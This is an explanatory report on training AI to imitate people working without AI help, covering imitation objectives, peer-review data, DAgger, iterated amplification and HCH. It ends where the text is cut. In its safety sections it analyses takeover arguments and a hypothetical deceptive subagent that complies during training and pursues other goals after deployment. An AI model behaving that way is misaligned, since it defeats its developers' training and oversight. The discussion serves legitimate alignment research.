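# Training AI to imitate people who work without AI: how realistic it is

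## What it means to train on unaided human work

In imitation learning, a demonstrator, usually a person, does a task, and an AI system learns to give the same outputs in the same situation. One proposal for building advanced AI safely is to train the system to reproduce what people would do, or what they would judge, without help from AI. The hope is that the finished system will then behave roughly as people do, which is at least familiar. Two practical problems are that developers do not train their best models by imitation alone, and that people now do a good deal of skilled work with help from chatbots.

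The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To answer a question, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine the probabilities. The goal of these adjustments depends on the stage of training.

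### Where the training signal comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect a huge corpus, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to predict each next token. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the correct answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole procedure that collects and filters the text. In this analogy, the target of pretraining is whatever reaches the corpus, including textbooks, tired students' forum posts, and any machine-written text that the filter lets through.

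Pretraining gives a model what *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls "broad linguistic competence and world knowledge". A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, because a list of questions on the internet often continues with another question. Developers train the model to answer them in later stages, which they call post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a question and a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model, says that this stage "explicitly teaches the model to imitate the well-crafted target response". A hired expert, an expert using a chatbot, or another model could write that response. Published training recipes differ on this, but the method works the same way in every case.

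Preference training gives the model judgments of answers instead of answers to copy. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Under either method, the answers can all come from the model itself. An AI can also do the judging. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Qian, 2025) lists AI-assisted preference data among the kinds of dataset in use, along with human-annotated data and data that a program can verify.

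Developers use that last kind for reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic checks. They supply a problem and a way to score attempts, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer against the rest of its group. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, training makes attempts like those two more likely and attempts like the other six less likely. This process uses no human solutions, and the check does not detect whether the two successful attempts used a method that no mathematician would use.

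These stages are less separate than the list suggests. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as RL agents trained with a penalty that grows as their behaviour drifts from a purely predictive "base policy". Some imitation therefore persists under RL, and how much depends on the size of the penalty and how strongly the reward favours different behaviour.

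### The imitation objective

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same quantity. Write *s* for a situation (a question, say, or a paper that needs a review) and *h* for the output that a human gave in it. A model with weights *θ* assigns that output some probability *p*. Over *N* recorded examples, training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(h_i \mid s_i)$$

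Each example carries a penalty that is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the human's actual output. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. For a long output such as an essay, the model assigns a probability to every token in turn, and the total penalty is the sum of the token penalties.

The formula rewards matching how often people do each thing, and has no term for the quality of the output. If seven in ten reviewers would reject a certain paper and three would accept it, a model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning 70% probability to rejection and 30% to acceptance, whatever the paper's merits.

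Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is a fairly stark example. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. A model that imitated those reviewers perfectly would miss the flaw about 78 times in 79, while one that caught it every time would score far worse on the formula despite being a better reviewer.

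Predicting each step well also does not guarantee that a long task will go as it would have if the person had done it. One mistake can lead to completely different events, leaving the imitator in a situation for which it may have no example to follow. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator meant to keep events much as they would have been if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every available action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. If its estimates add up to 0.95, it asks one time in twenty. The queries quickly become rare, but someone has to be available to answer them, and under the proposal at issue, has to do so without AI.

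### Copying work and copying judgement

"What people would do or judge" covers two training targets. One is work, meaning the thing a person makes, such as a proof or a translation. The other is judgement, meaning a person's verdict on a thing, such as a grade or a choice between two drafts. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning already copied people in one of these ways without calling it imitation. Translation systems copied translators, and object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures. He named reinforcement learning as the most prominent exception.

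Human judgement can enter training in two ways. A model may simply learn to predict a judge's verdict, in which case it imitates the judge. Or a developer may use the predicted verdict as a reward for a different model, as in RLHF. The reward model in RLHF imitates human judges, but the language model trained against it does not imitate anyone, because it moves towards whatever scores well, including answers that no judge could have written. A proposal to "imitate human judgement" could mean either arrangement, but only a model that stops at predicting verdicts would behave as people do.

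Feedback is also easier to collect than demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, notes that imitation data has to come from experts on the task, while non-experts can often provide feedback.

AI help may also affect the two targets differently. The best evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs, while the permissive policy allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing the review, but not for evaluating the paper. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, Kim and colleagues compared 1,686 that were randomly moved to the conservative policy with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one. Mean scores were nearly identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, but reviews under the permissive policy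 were about 7% longer. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviewers gave a larger share of their reports to summary and a smaller share to originality.

Taken at face value, the result means that a developer who wanted only the scores could have used either set of ICML reviews, while one who wanted the text would have got a somewhat different target from each. But the result provides little evidence about heavier AI help, because the experiment compared a little help with somewhat less. The permissive policy prohibited the uses most likely to change a verdict, such as asking an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some reviewers under each policy also broke its rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban reported using an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at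 least one use that it disallowed.

### Three senses of "unaided"

Unaided human work ordinarily means what a person produces or judges without using an AI system during the task. If the person uses one, the work is AI-aided. This definition still needs a rule for what counts as using AI. ICML's conservative policy strictly prohibited LLMs "except for inadvertent use in tools that are not traditionally LLM-based", such as web search and spelling checkers. The exception is sensible, but it allows a reviewer to read the AI summary at the top of a search results page. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed a 2026 experiment with one unassisted condition and two in which reviewers can consult an LLM inside the reviewing site. The organisers log every exchange with that LLM, but they can't tell from the log whether reviewers in the unassisted condition used AI elsewhere.

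A stricter meaning of unaided work takes account of the person's history, since somebody who uses no AI today may still work differently because of the AI they used last year. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the change and in 22.4% of 648 done without AI afterwards. Both sets are unaided in the ordinary sense, but a model trained on the later set would learn to find fewer adenomas. The Decoder adds that the study was observational and involved a single AI system and only highly experienced clinicians, so the cause of the drop is open to dispute. The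 result is still a reason not to assume that people who stop using AI work as they did before they started.

The third meaning concerns the world around the person rather than the person. Hubinger and colleagues think the most promising use of a predictive model is to have it predict "humans doing complex tasks in the absence of AIs". The developer conditions the model by giving it some context, perhaps a date, a source and an opening line, and the model predicts what would follow. Nobody actually does the task. "Unaided" describes the scenario in the context, and the training corpus may contain plenty of AI-aided work.

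Suppose a developer wants an unaided review of a paper submitted to ICML in January 2026. If "unaided" means only that no AI helps during the task, the developer can assign the paper to a reviewer under ICML's conservative policy, which prohibits AI use, and keep the review. ICML collected roughly 53,000 reviews under that policy. They concern current papers, and the reviewers may have spent years around chatbots and picked up some of their phrasing. Not all of the reviews were unaided, either. Pangram, a classifier of AI-generated text, rated an estimated 52.2% of reviews for conservative-policy papers as human-written. Such classifiers make mistakes, but the survey answers also suggest that some reviewers used AI.

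If the reviewer must never have been influenced by AI, hardly anyone qualified to review the paper is eligible. The closest substitute is an archive of old reviews, such as those from 2019. These reflect the habits of people who had never used a chatbot, but they discuss other papers and older methods, so a model would have to generalize from them to review a 2026 paper.

A developer can't collect a review from a reviewer in a world without AI, so the developer gives the model the paper, adds context that places the paper in such a world, and uses the model's prediction of the review. If the paper is about language models, the scenario contradicts itself, because nobody in that world would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this kind of problem, in which a model that receives context inconsistent with reality may treat it as staged, like a scene from a film, and predict accordingly.

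Researchers disagree about which humans AI should imitate and whether training should stop at imitation. Some favor imitating people who work without AI. The safety argument for this is the one that *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes for imitating humans generally: a system that took control of humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Others favor imitating people who have AI help, as in iterated amplification, where a person with access to the current model produces the training targets for the next. Still others expect training to go beyond imitation because, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source.

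## The case for imitating people who work without AI

If a model does only what a certain person would do, it will not do anything that this person would never do. That is the main attraction of imitation as a route to safe AI. The argument is simplest when the person works without AI, because an AI-aided demonstration mixes the person's behaviour with the tool's, and facts about what people never do reveal little about the tool. (Hubinger and colleagues have a similar reason for wanting predictive models to predict people in a world without AI.)

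### A household to copy

Michael Cohen's 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes one version of the idea. A group of people live in a house with a computer that shows them images, videos or messages, and they respond by typing. A model learns to predict what the household would type in response. Cohen wanted the people to be happy and to earnestly try to follow instructions. Once the predictions are good enough, the developer freezes the model and runs many copies of it at much faster than human speed. Cohen hoped that enough copies could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, though he admitted in the discussion that he could not yet defend a specific estimate of how many copies would be enough.

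In that discussion he also described a version that never stops learning. At each step, the predictor estimates how much it would learn from seeing the household's next action. If the estimate is above some threshold, the real people act. Otherwise the predictor acts for them. This means the predictor handles familiar requests alone and leaves unfamiliar ones to the household.

If the household acts once in a thousand steps, its members do not remember the other 999, so the predictor learns to imitate people who are partway through a job they don't remember starting. Cohen agreed that, on a programming task, even a perfect imitation would behave like a programmer with amnesia who can read the record and leave notes.

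Cohen was also fairly open to the use of tools. When a commenter suggested giving the imitations access to a better model of the world, he replied that the household could have a second computer running another predictor. The household would then be working with AI, and its keystrokes would partly reflect that predictor's errors.

### Why a takeover would be bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter give the fullest argument that an AI trained to imitate people would not wipe them out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that predicts a human will do so has made a very basic mistake. And very few people who gained that control would accept human extinction. A system that took over and let everyone die would therefore fail as an imitation in both respects. Training pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts the opposite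 should have to justify every step. They answer six attempts to do this, and the abstract published with the paper in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 lists the same six.

The claim is only about extinction. People commit fraud and write malware, so a model that imitated them accurately would do these things as often as they do.

The argument also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people accurately, even in how often it takes very rare actions. The usual training objective does little to ensure this, because it penalises a model only for giving too little probability to what the human did. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at every step, it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something no human would do. Its average penalty rises by about 0.000001, which no developer would notice, but over a million steps it has a 63% chance of doing such a thing at least once.

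I wouldn't give this much weight on its own, since random slips mostly produce nonsense, and taking over the world would presumably require a long series of coordinated actions. A critic needs some reason why the slips would all point the same way, and two of the six arguments include one.

### Planning better than a person

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model trained to reproduce human decisions will probably learn to plan, because those decisions come partly from planning. But it probably won't plan exactly as humans do. A person might plan only a few weeks ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns to plan without those limits. Gaining power is useful for almost any goal if the planner has no limits, so this error could be dangerous.

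We can expect errors in this direction because learning methods tend toward simple explanations of their data, and "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter call this the Simplicity of Optimality Argument.

They reply that the model has to explain all of its data. Even if every recorded action in a few contexts happened to be optimal, a model that used optimal planning there and human planning everywhere else would be more complicated than one that used human planning throughout. A developer also could not easily collect only optimal actions by accident, because people generally can't recognise them. They also think the argument relies on two different ideas of competence. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is being very thorough, but is not seizing control of the world to make sure the paper turns out well.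 If "optimal" means seizing control in that way, no human has ever provided an example of it.

Cohen had made a version of this reply to Krueger in 2019, in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?* He argued that a predictor might consider the hypothesis that the household plans with superhuman skill towards some goal, but the household's ordinary behaviour would immediately rule it out. Krueger called this "a very good argument" and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. He still worried that neural networks may learn in sudden jumps. A network might discover planning in general before it learned the human restrictions on it, and could be dangerous in between.

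I think the reply mostly works for a finished model. People take shortcuts, forget things and change their minds, and an unlimited planner would predict all of this badly, even in situations that offer no route to power. Krueger's dangerous period matters less if the developer trains on recordings, because the half-trained network's outputs are only scored and nobody acts on them. It matters more for the version of the household that learns on the job, where safety depends on the predictor detecting when it is still uncertain. A network that has just learned the wrong idea may be quite confident.

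### A hidden agent inside the imitator

The other argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. It describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has other goals and expects a chance to pursue them later. Its examples concern reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter first adapt the argument to imitation.

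In the rewritten version, the network has two parts. One computes what a human would do, and the other, a "subagent" with its own goals, decides whether to output that answer. The subagent believes that its outputs during training change the network's weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the outside world. It therefore approves the human answer throughout training, to keep its goals from being trained away, and does something else after deployment. On the training data, this network behaves the same as an honest imitator.

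Cohen and Hutter's first reply is that the subagent has no reason to hold those beliefs. It exists only because it helped the network predict people, and everything it has ever affected happened inside a short computation that ended when the network output its prediction. It may need to know a lot about the world to predict people, but it doesn't need a theory of how its own choices change that world, and such a theory would make it more complicated.

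This reply seems weaker for language models than for a generic predictor. Recent text often discusses training, weights and deployment, so a good model of that text has to represent those ideas somehow. Representing facts about neural networks is still different from applying them to oneself, and Cohen and Hutter rely on that difference. Whether a given network does both is an empirical question, and they report no experiments.

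Their second reply is that training should gradually repurpose the weights that implement the subagent. During training, the subagent does nothing useful except approve the human answer, and a constant "yes" would do that equally well. Its weights could improve predictions if they did something else. The subagent can't prevent this change because, essentially, it can only approve the human answer or not, which is far too little control to cancel the many separate adjustments that training makes to its weights.

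The subagent might share its weights with the rest of the model. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of an audio clip. If the developer stops training it on audio, it gradually loses the ability to name artists as the shared weights adapt to pictures. They concede that this is not "a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how future networks are built. I'd add that the argument doesn't show how fast the subagent would fade. If it fades slowly, some of it could survive until the developer stops training.

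The second reply also works much better for imitation than for reinforcement learning (RL), which might preserve a part of the network that plans towards goals because it raises the reward. Cohen and Hutter do not examine whether the reply works for RL. In their conclusion, they contrast the small risk from imitators with the risk from RL agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible. Their reassurance does not apply to a model that started as an imitator and was then trained with RL. Developers commonly penalise such a model for drifting from its predictive base, but Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the base is a Bayesian imitator.

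### How small errors add up

Suppose the model makes mistakes but there is no hidden agent. In situations that the person reached, the model chooses a different action from the person once in a thousand steps, an error rate of *ε* = 0.001. Suppose also that a task has *T* = 100 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the worst case for plain copying, also called behaviour cloning:

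$$\text{extra mistakes} \le T^2\varepsilon = 100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$$

The chance of at least one slip in the first 100 steps is roughly *Tε*, or 0.1. After a slip, the model may have no examples to follow, so it might go wrong at every remaining step. At most 100 steps remain, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about 0.1 × 100, or 10.

This is somewhat pessimistic, because most slips happen partway through. Ross and colleagues quote an exact formula for one bad case, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. With these numbers, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. For a task ten times as long, it gives about 284, which is sixty times as many.

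Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the model learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The model attempts the task itself and reaches situations of its own, including bad ones.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the labels to the dataset, retrains the model on everything, and returns to step 2.

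The model now has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The number of extra mistakes is then about *uTε*, plus a constant that does not grow with *T*. Here *ε* is the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches, and *u* is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so *u* is small. If *u* is 1, the main term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for plain copying. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* is 100 and the main term is 10, the same as for plain copying.

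Newer theory is more favorable to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study copying with the logarithmic penalty, which language models use in pretraining and fine-tuning. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and some setting of the model's weights matches the demonstrator exactly, the imitator's shortfall can grow in proportion to the task's length, *T*, instead of *T*². In that setting, interactive correction has no general advantage. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not fall further behind the demonstrator as the task got longer.

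People don't fit those conditions very well. Foster and colleagues find that when demonstrators vary, as people do, the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator can still grow with *T*² in the worst case, although it need not when mistakes are recoverable. The demonstrators in the robot and Atari tests were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people. No neural network matches a person exactly, either. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the trained model with the best one its architecture allows, and show that for any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the guaranteed bound on the gap between the two grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Other methods can in principle avoid this, but they involve trade-offs between computation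 and data.

So a developer who wants to copy people over long tasks still has good reason to want corrections, but giving them is hard work. In robotics, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that experts struggle to correct a system when control keeps switching between them and the machine. One variant lets the expert decide when to step in.

Researchers who train language models this way have largely replaced the human teacher with another model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix bugs in real software, with a larger language model as the teacher. The small model and the teacher took turns acting, and the teacher labelled every turn, including those the small model had taken. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%.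 These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best alternative training method.

They had 2,338 training tasks. If each attempt took 50 turns, a single pass would need about 117,000 labels. Before giving each label, a human teacher would have to understand an unfamiliar codebase and the model's half-finished attempt, and the proposal here would require doing so without an AI assistant. That could be affordable for a narrow job, but I find it hard to imagine for a general-purpose model.

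In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the model starts a task, and at a random turn an expert takes over and finishes it. The expert is again a model, but a person would probably find one handover easier than labelling every turn. However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies, because the expert's actions lead to the situations after the handover.

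### Asking for help when there are no second attempts

DAgger also assumes that the learner can start again. That assumption holds in a racing game, but a sales representative who offends a client can't reset the relationship. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a world without resets. Their setup is much like the household that steps in when the predictor is unsure, but they also prove theorems about it.

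The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well they fit the evidence so far. At each step, it takes the most credible models and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These are the deliberate underestimates described earlier. The leftover probability goes to asking the demonstrator, so the imitator is more likely to ask when the models' predictions differ more.

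A toy example has a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are about half a million candidate models of the agent. At step 1,000 of one run, the credible candidates gave a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Most steps contained no request from a client, though, and it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that did.

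The main theorem addresses the weakness in the ordinary training objective. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator acting instead. So the imitator should not do things the person wouldn't, though it might not do everything the person would.

The theorem that limits how often the imitator asks is too loose to be informative in the restaurant example. Its limit contains a constant that depends on how cautious the imitator is, and I calculate that constant as about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if every candidate starts with equal weight. The quantity being limited could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway. The theorem about unlikely events uses the same constant. The toy imitator did far better than its guarantee, which is encouraging, but that evidence comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

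The result also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues say is infeasible in many realistic settings. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning in later work. They suggest replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which would keep an RL agent's behavior close to that of this more cautious kind of imitator. The proposal is still theoretical, and running it would require approximations that nobody has yet shown to preserve the guarantee.

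### People in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?* that even a perfect imitation of a person could be unsafe, because people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

An imitator would meet such circumstances often. It might run thousands of times faster than a person, work alongside huge numbers of copies of itself, or discover evidence that it isn't human. Nobody has experienced these things, so there is no record of how people respond to them. A person in that position might panic, or might become ambitious if they managed thousands of copies of themselves.

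The same gap affects Cohen and Hutter's argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, but none has had a realistic opportunity to, so the historical record doesn't show what people would do with one. Their argument depends mostly on their second claim, that very few people who gained such control would accept extinction. That seems right to me, but it doesn't rule out a permanent dictatorship.

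Cohen's main reply in 2019 was that these were good questions but minor ones compared with the risk from AI systems that pursue inhuman goals. He did not expect everyone to end up dead if the household consisted of well-adjusted people, however strange things became for the imitations. He suggested checking whether the real people try to take over the world when the predictor calls them in. If they don't, a good imitation won't either.

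He also argued that the imitation's values need not be exactly right. Modelling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an enormous error, and smaller errors don't seem likely to end the world. Operators would also keep some control, since they can set tasks that people can do and reward the imitations for doing them.

I find the point about proportion persuasive as a comparison between two kinds of AI, but less comforting about imitation itself. Calling in the household lets the predictor learn what its members would do in a strange situation, but it doesn't make their response wise. The real people also wouldn't be in quite the same situation as the imitation, because they know that they are human, that they are sitting in a house, and that they can go home later.

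Running thousands of copies of one household adds a further problem, because they all share the same blind spots. In an ordinary organisation, a colleague with a different temperament can catch one employee's bad judgement, but a message that manipulates one copy will probably manipulate the rest. Training on many different households would help, and Cohen's design allows it by labelling each household and letting the operator choose which one to imitate. But somebody then has to recruit all those households and keep them available to answer questions.

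## The case for imitating people who have AI help

A system that copies people perfectly can do only what people can do. Paul Christiano discusses this limit in his Arbital essay *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. Apprenticeship learning is imitation learning with a human expert as the demonstrator. Christiano argues that the difficulty with this approach is getting the system to perform as well as it could, whereas with most approaches to AI safety it is keeping the system well behaved as it becomes more capable.

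The essay describes two kinds of learner. A liberal learner works out what the expert is trying to achieve and pursues that by whatever means look best. A conservative learner has to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large set, which effectively means copying the expert closely. Christiano works with the conservative learner because he doesn't trust a machine's guess at the expert's goals as a basis for judging plans that look nothing like the expert's. The drawback is that the AI can only do a task if a person can already do it in roughly the same way.

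He tries to get around this by having the AI imitate a person who has a set of AI assistants, which are trained in the same way. If the assistants make the person more capable, an AI that imitates the assisted person may do better than the person alone. That AI can then serve as a better assistant in the next round.

A chess player, for example, might want one assistant to evaluate moves and another to point out what matters in the position. The player would have to demonstrate those jobs too, which adds to the set of tasks. The player also becomes superfluous if they follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the move that the assistant rates highest. The arrangement then amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive human in the middle. Christiano concedes this, and says that a convincing demonstration would need a domain where the person adds a lot more than a mechanical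 rule could.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the choice between two designs for a city's transit system to explain why unaided people may be poor teachers. A developer could train a model to copy human judgments of the designs, but those judgments may be far from the best available. The developer could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. Using a quicker measure, such as user satisfaction ratings, could lead a capable model to make the system look better than it is or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

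A person who can't judge a whole design can still ask smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, what each one costs, and what could go wrong. The question about usefulness can be split further into questions about particular routes and groups of riders, likely demand, and how often the trains will be late. Copies of the model answer these questions, and the person combines the answers. Combining them involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that the model learns those along with the facts.

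This kind of teamwork can be very wasteful and still be useful for training. If ten copies of the model under a person's direction do 10% better than one copy, their joint answer is a better training target than what the one copy produces. The copies can also work one after another, and nobody has to manage rivalries between them.

### How iterated amplification works

The method starts with a person, *H*, and a model, *X*. The expression Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) stands for the person working with several copies of the current model. In the 2018 version, the person answers a question *Q* by putting *k* subquestions to the model, one at a time, and then writing an answer in light of the replies:

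$$\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)(Q) = H\big(Q,\; Q_1, X(Q_1),\; \ldots,\; Q_k, X(Q_k)\big)$$

*X* trains on these answers just as it would train on answers from *H* alone.

No person could answer enough questions this way, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, *H'*. It learns to imitate the person's part of the job, which is choosing subquestions and drawing conclusions from the replies. Four processes run side by side:

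1. The person answers questions with help from *X*, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. *H'* trains on those records to predict what the person does.
3. *H'* takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with help from *X*.
4. *X* trains to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first *X* replies at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. *X* therefore starts by learning to copy unaided human work. Once *X* can answer easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, then *X* learns those answers too, and so on. The person's behaviour depends on *X*'s replies, which keep changing, so *H'* needs fresh examples from somebody working with the newest version of *X* until training ends.

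The argument for safety proceeds one round at a time. Suppose the current model is a harmless assistant, and a sensible person with harmless assistants gives harmless answers. A model that copies those answers accurately should also be harmless, and it becomes the assistant for the next round. The weak point is the assumption that the copying is accurate, because any error the model picks up in one round becomes part of the help the person gets in the next.

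### What the 2018 experiments tested

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote a short program for each of five puzzles to replace the human *H* and split up the questions. A computer can check the answers to all five puzzles, so the researchers could compare amplification with ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers.

| Puzzle | What the model had to work out | Calls to the program standing in for *H* |
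|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | Where an item ends up after up to 63 rounds of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
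| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

The shuffling puzzle is the easiest to follow. To find where a card ends up after twelve identical shuffles, the program queries *X* for the card's position after six, then for where a card starting from that position ends up after six more. For two or three shuffles, the program doesn't need *X* because it can look up the effect of each single shuffle. Once *X* has learned those answers, the program can use them for four to seven shuffles. The hardest questions, with 32 to 63 shuffles, come three doublings after that.

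Errors can build up quickly in a scheme like this. Suppose *X* copies its targets with 99% accuracy at each of the five levels, every target above the first level depends on two correct replies from the level below, and errors are independent. By the fifth level, *X* would be right only about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed accuracy falling slightly from one level to the next during training. But *X* learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, so it must have lost much less accuracy than this calculation predicts.

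Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, because the system had to produce its own targets, but it needed far less outside expertise. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the program standing in for *H* at most 24,000 times per puzzle. A person spending five minutes on each call would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. That is affordable, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

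The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable when someone knows how to break the problem down. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence that people can break down interesting real problems.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in 2016, describes an idealised version of this arrangement. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls the whole process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

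Nobody can build a perfect imitator, so the post also defines a version that uses a real prediction algorithm, *P*. The machine's answer is *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same machine. *P* only has to predict one person with an imperfect assistant, not the infinite tree. Christiano pointed out that the result can't be more capable than *P*, and guessed that it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between usefulness and safety, because a Hugh who is cautious about using the machine's answers gets less done but is more likely to give answers that reflect what he wants.

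A commenter called cousin_it objected that many different processes might satisfy the definition. Suppose Hugh always puts his own question to the machine and repeats whatever it replies. Then any reply at all is consistent with the machine imitating Hugh. A training run avoids the extreme case because it starts from a person whose assistant is useless, so the early answers have to come from the person. (People disagree about whether HCH favours imitating aided or unaided humans, since each Hugh gets help, but only from imitations of Hugh.)

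### Many short thinkers in place of one long one

In an earlier definition of the same idea, Christiano imagined spending a few days on a question with access to an oracle that could give his considered judgement on every other question. He hoped that a large enough tree of such people would reach the same conclusions as one person thinking for a very long time.

One defender of this idea explained it on a forum with the example of buying a house. A buyer might consider 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and want to check 20 features of every neighbourhood, such as safety, price and whether there is anything fun to do. That makes 120,000 checks. At half an hour each, they would take one person about thirty years of full-time work, but clones could do one check each. Another clone would read the 20 reports on each neighbourhood and form an overall view, and others would compare the 6,000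 neighbourhoods in pairs. Thirteen rounds of comparisons would leave a winner, and no clone would have worked for very long.

The example works because house-hunting divides neatly into separate tasks. The clone checking crime in one neighbourhood doesn't need to know what another clone found out about parks. Many problems are harder to divide. In a difficult proof, for instance, a discovery in one part may show that the original division was a mistake.

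Supporters of HCH accept that it assumes problems can be divided, and some treat the comparison with long thought as only a helpful intuition. For safety purposes, they need the weaker claim that a large team of non-expert copies can do as well as an expert.

### Ten minutes each

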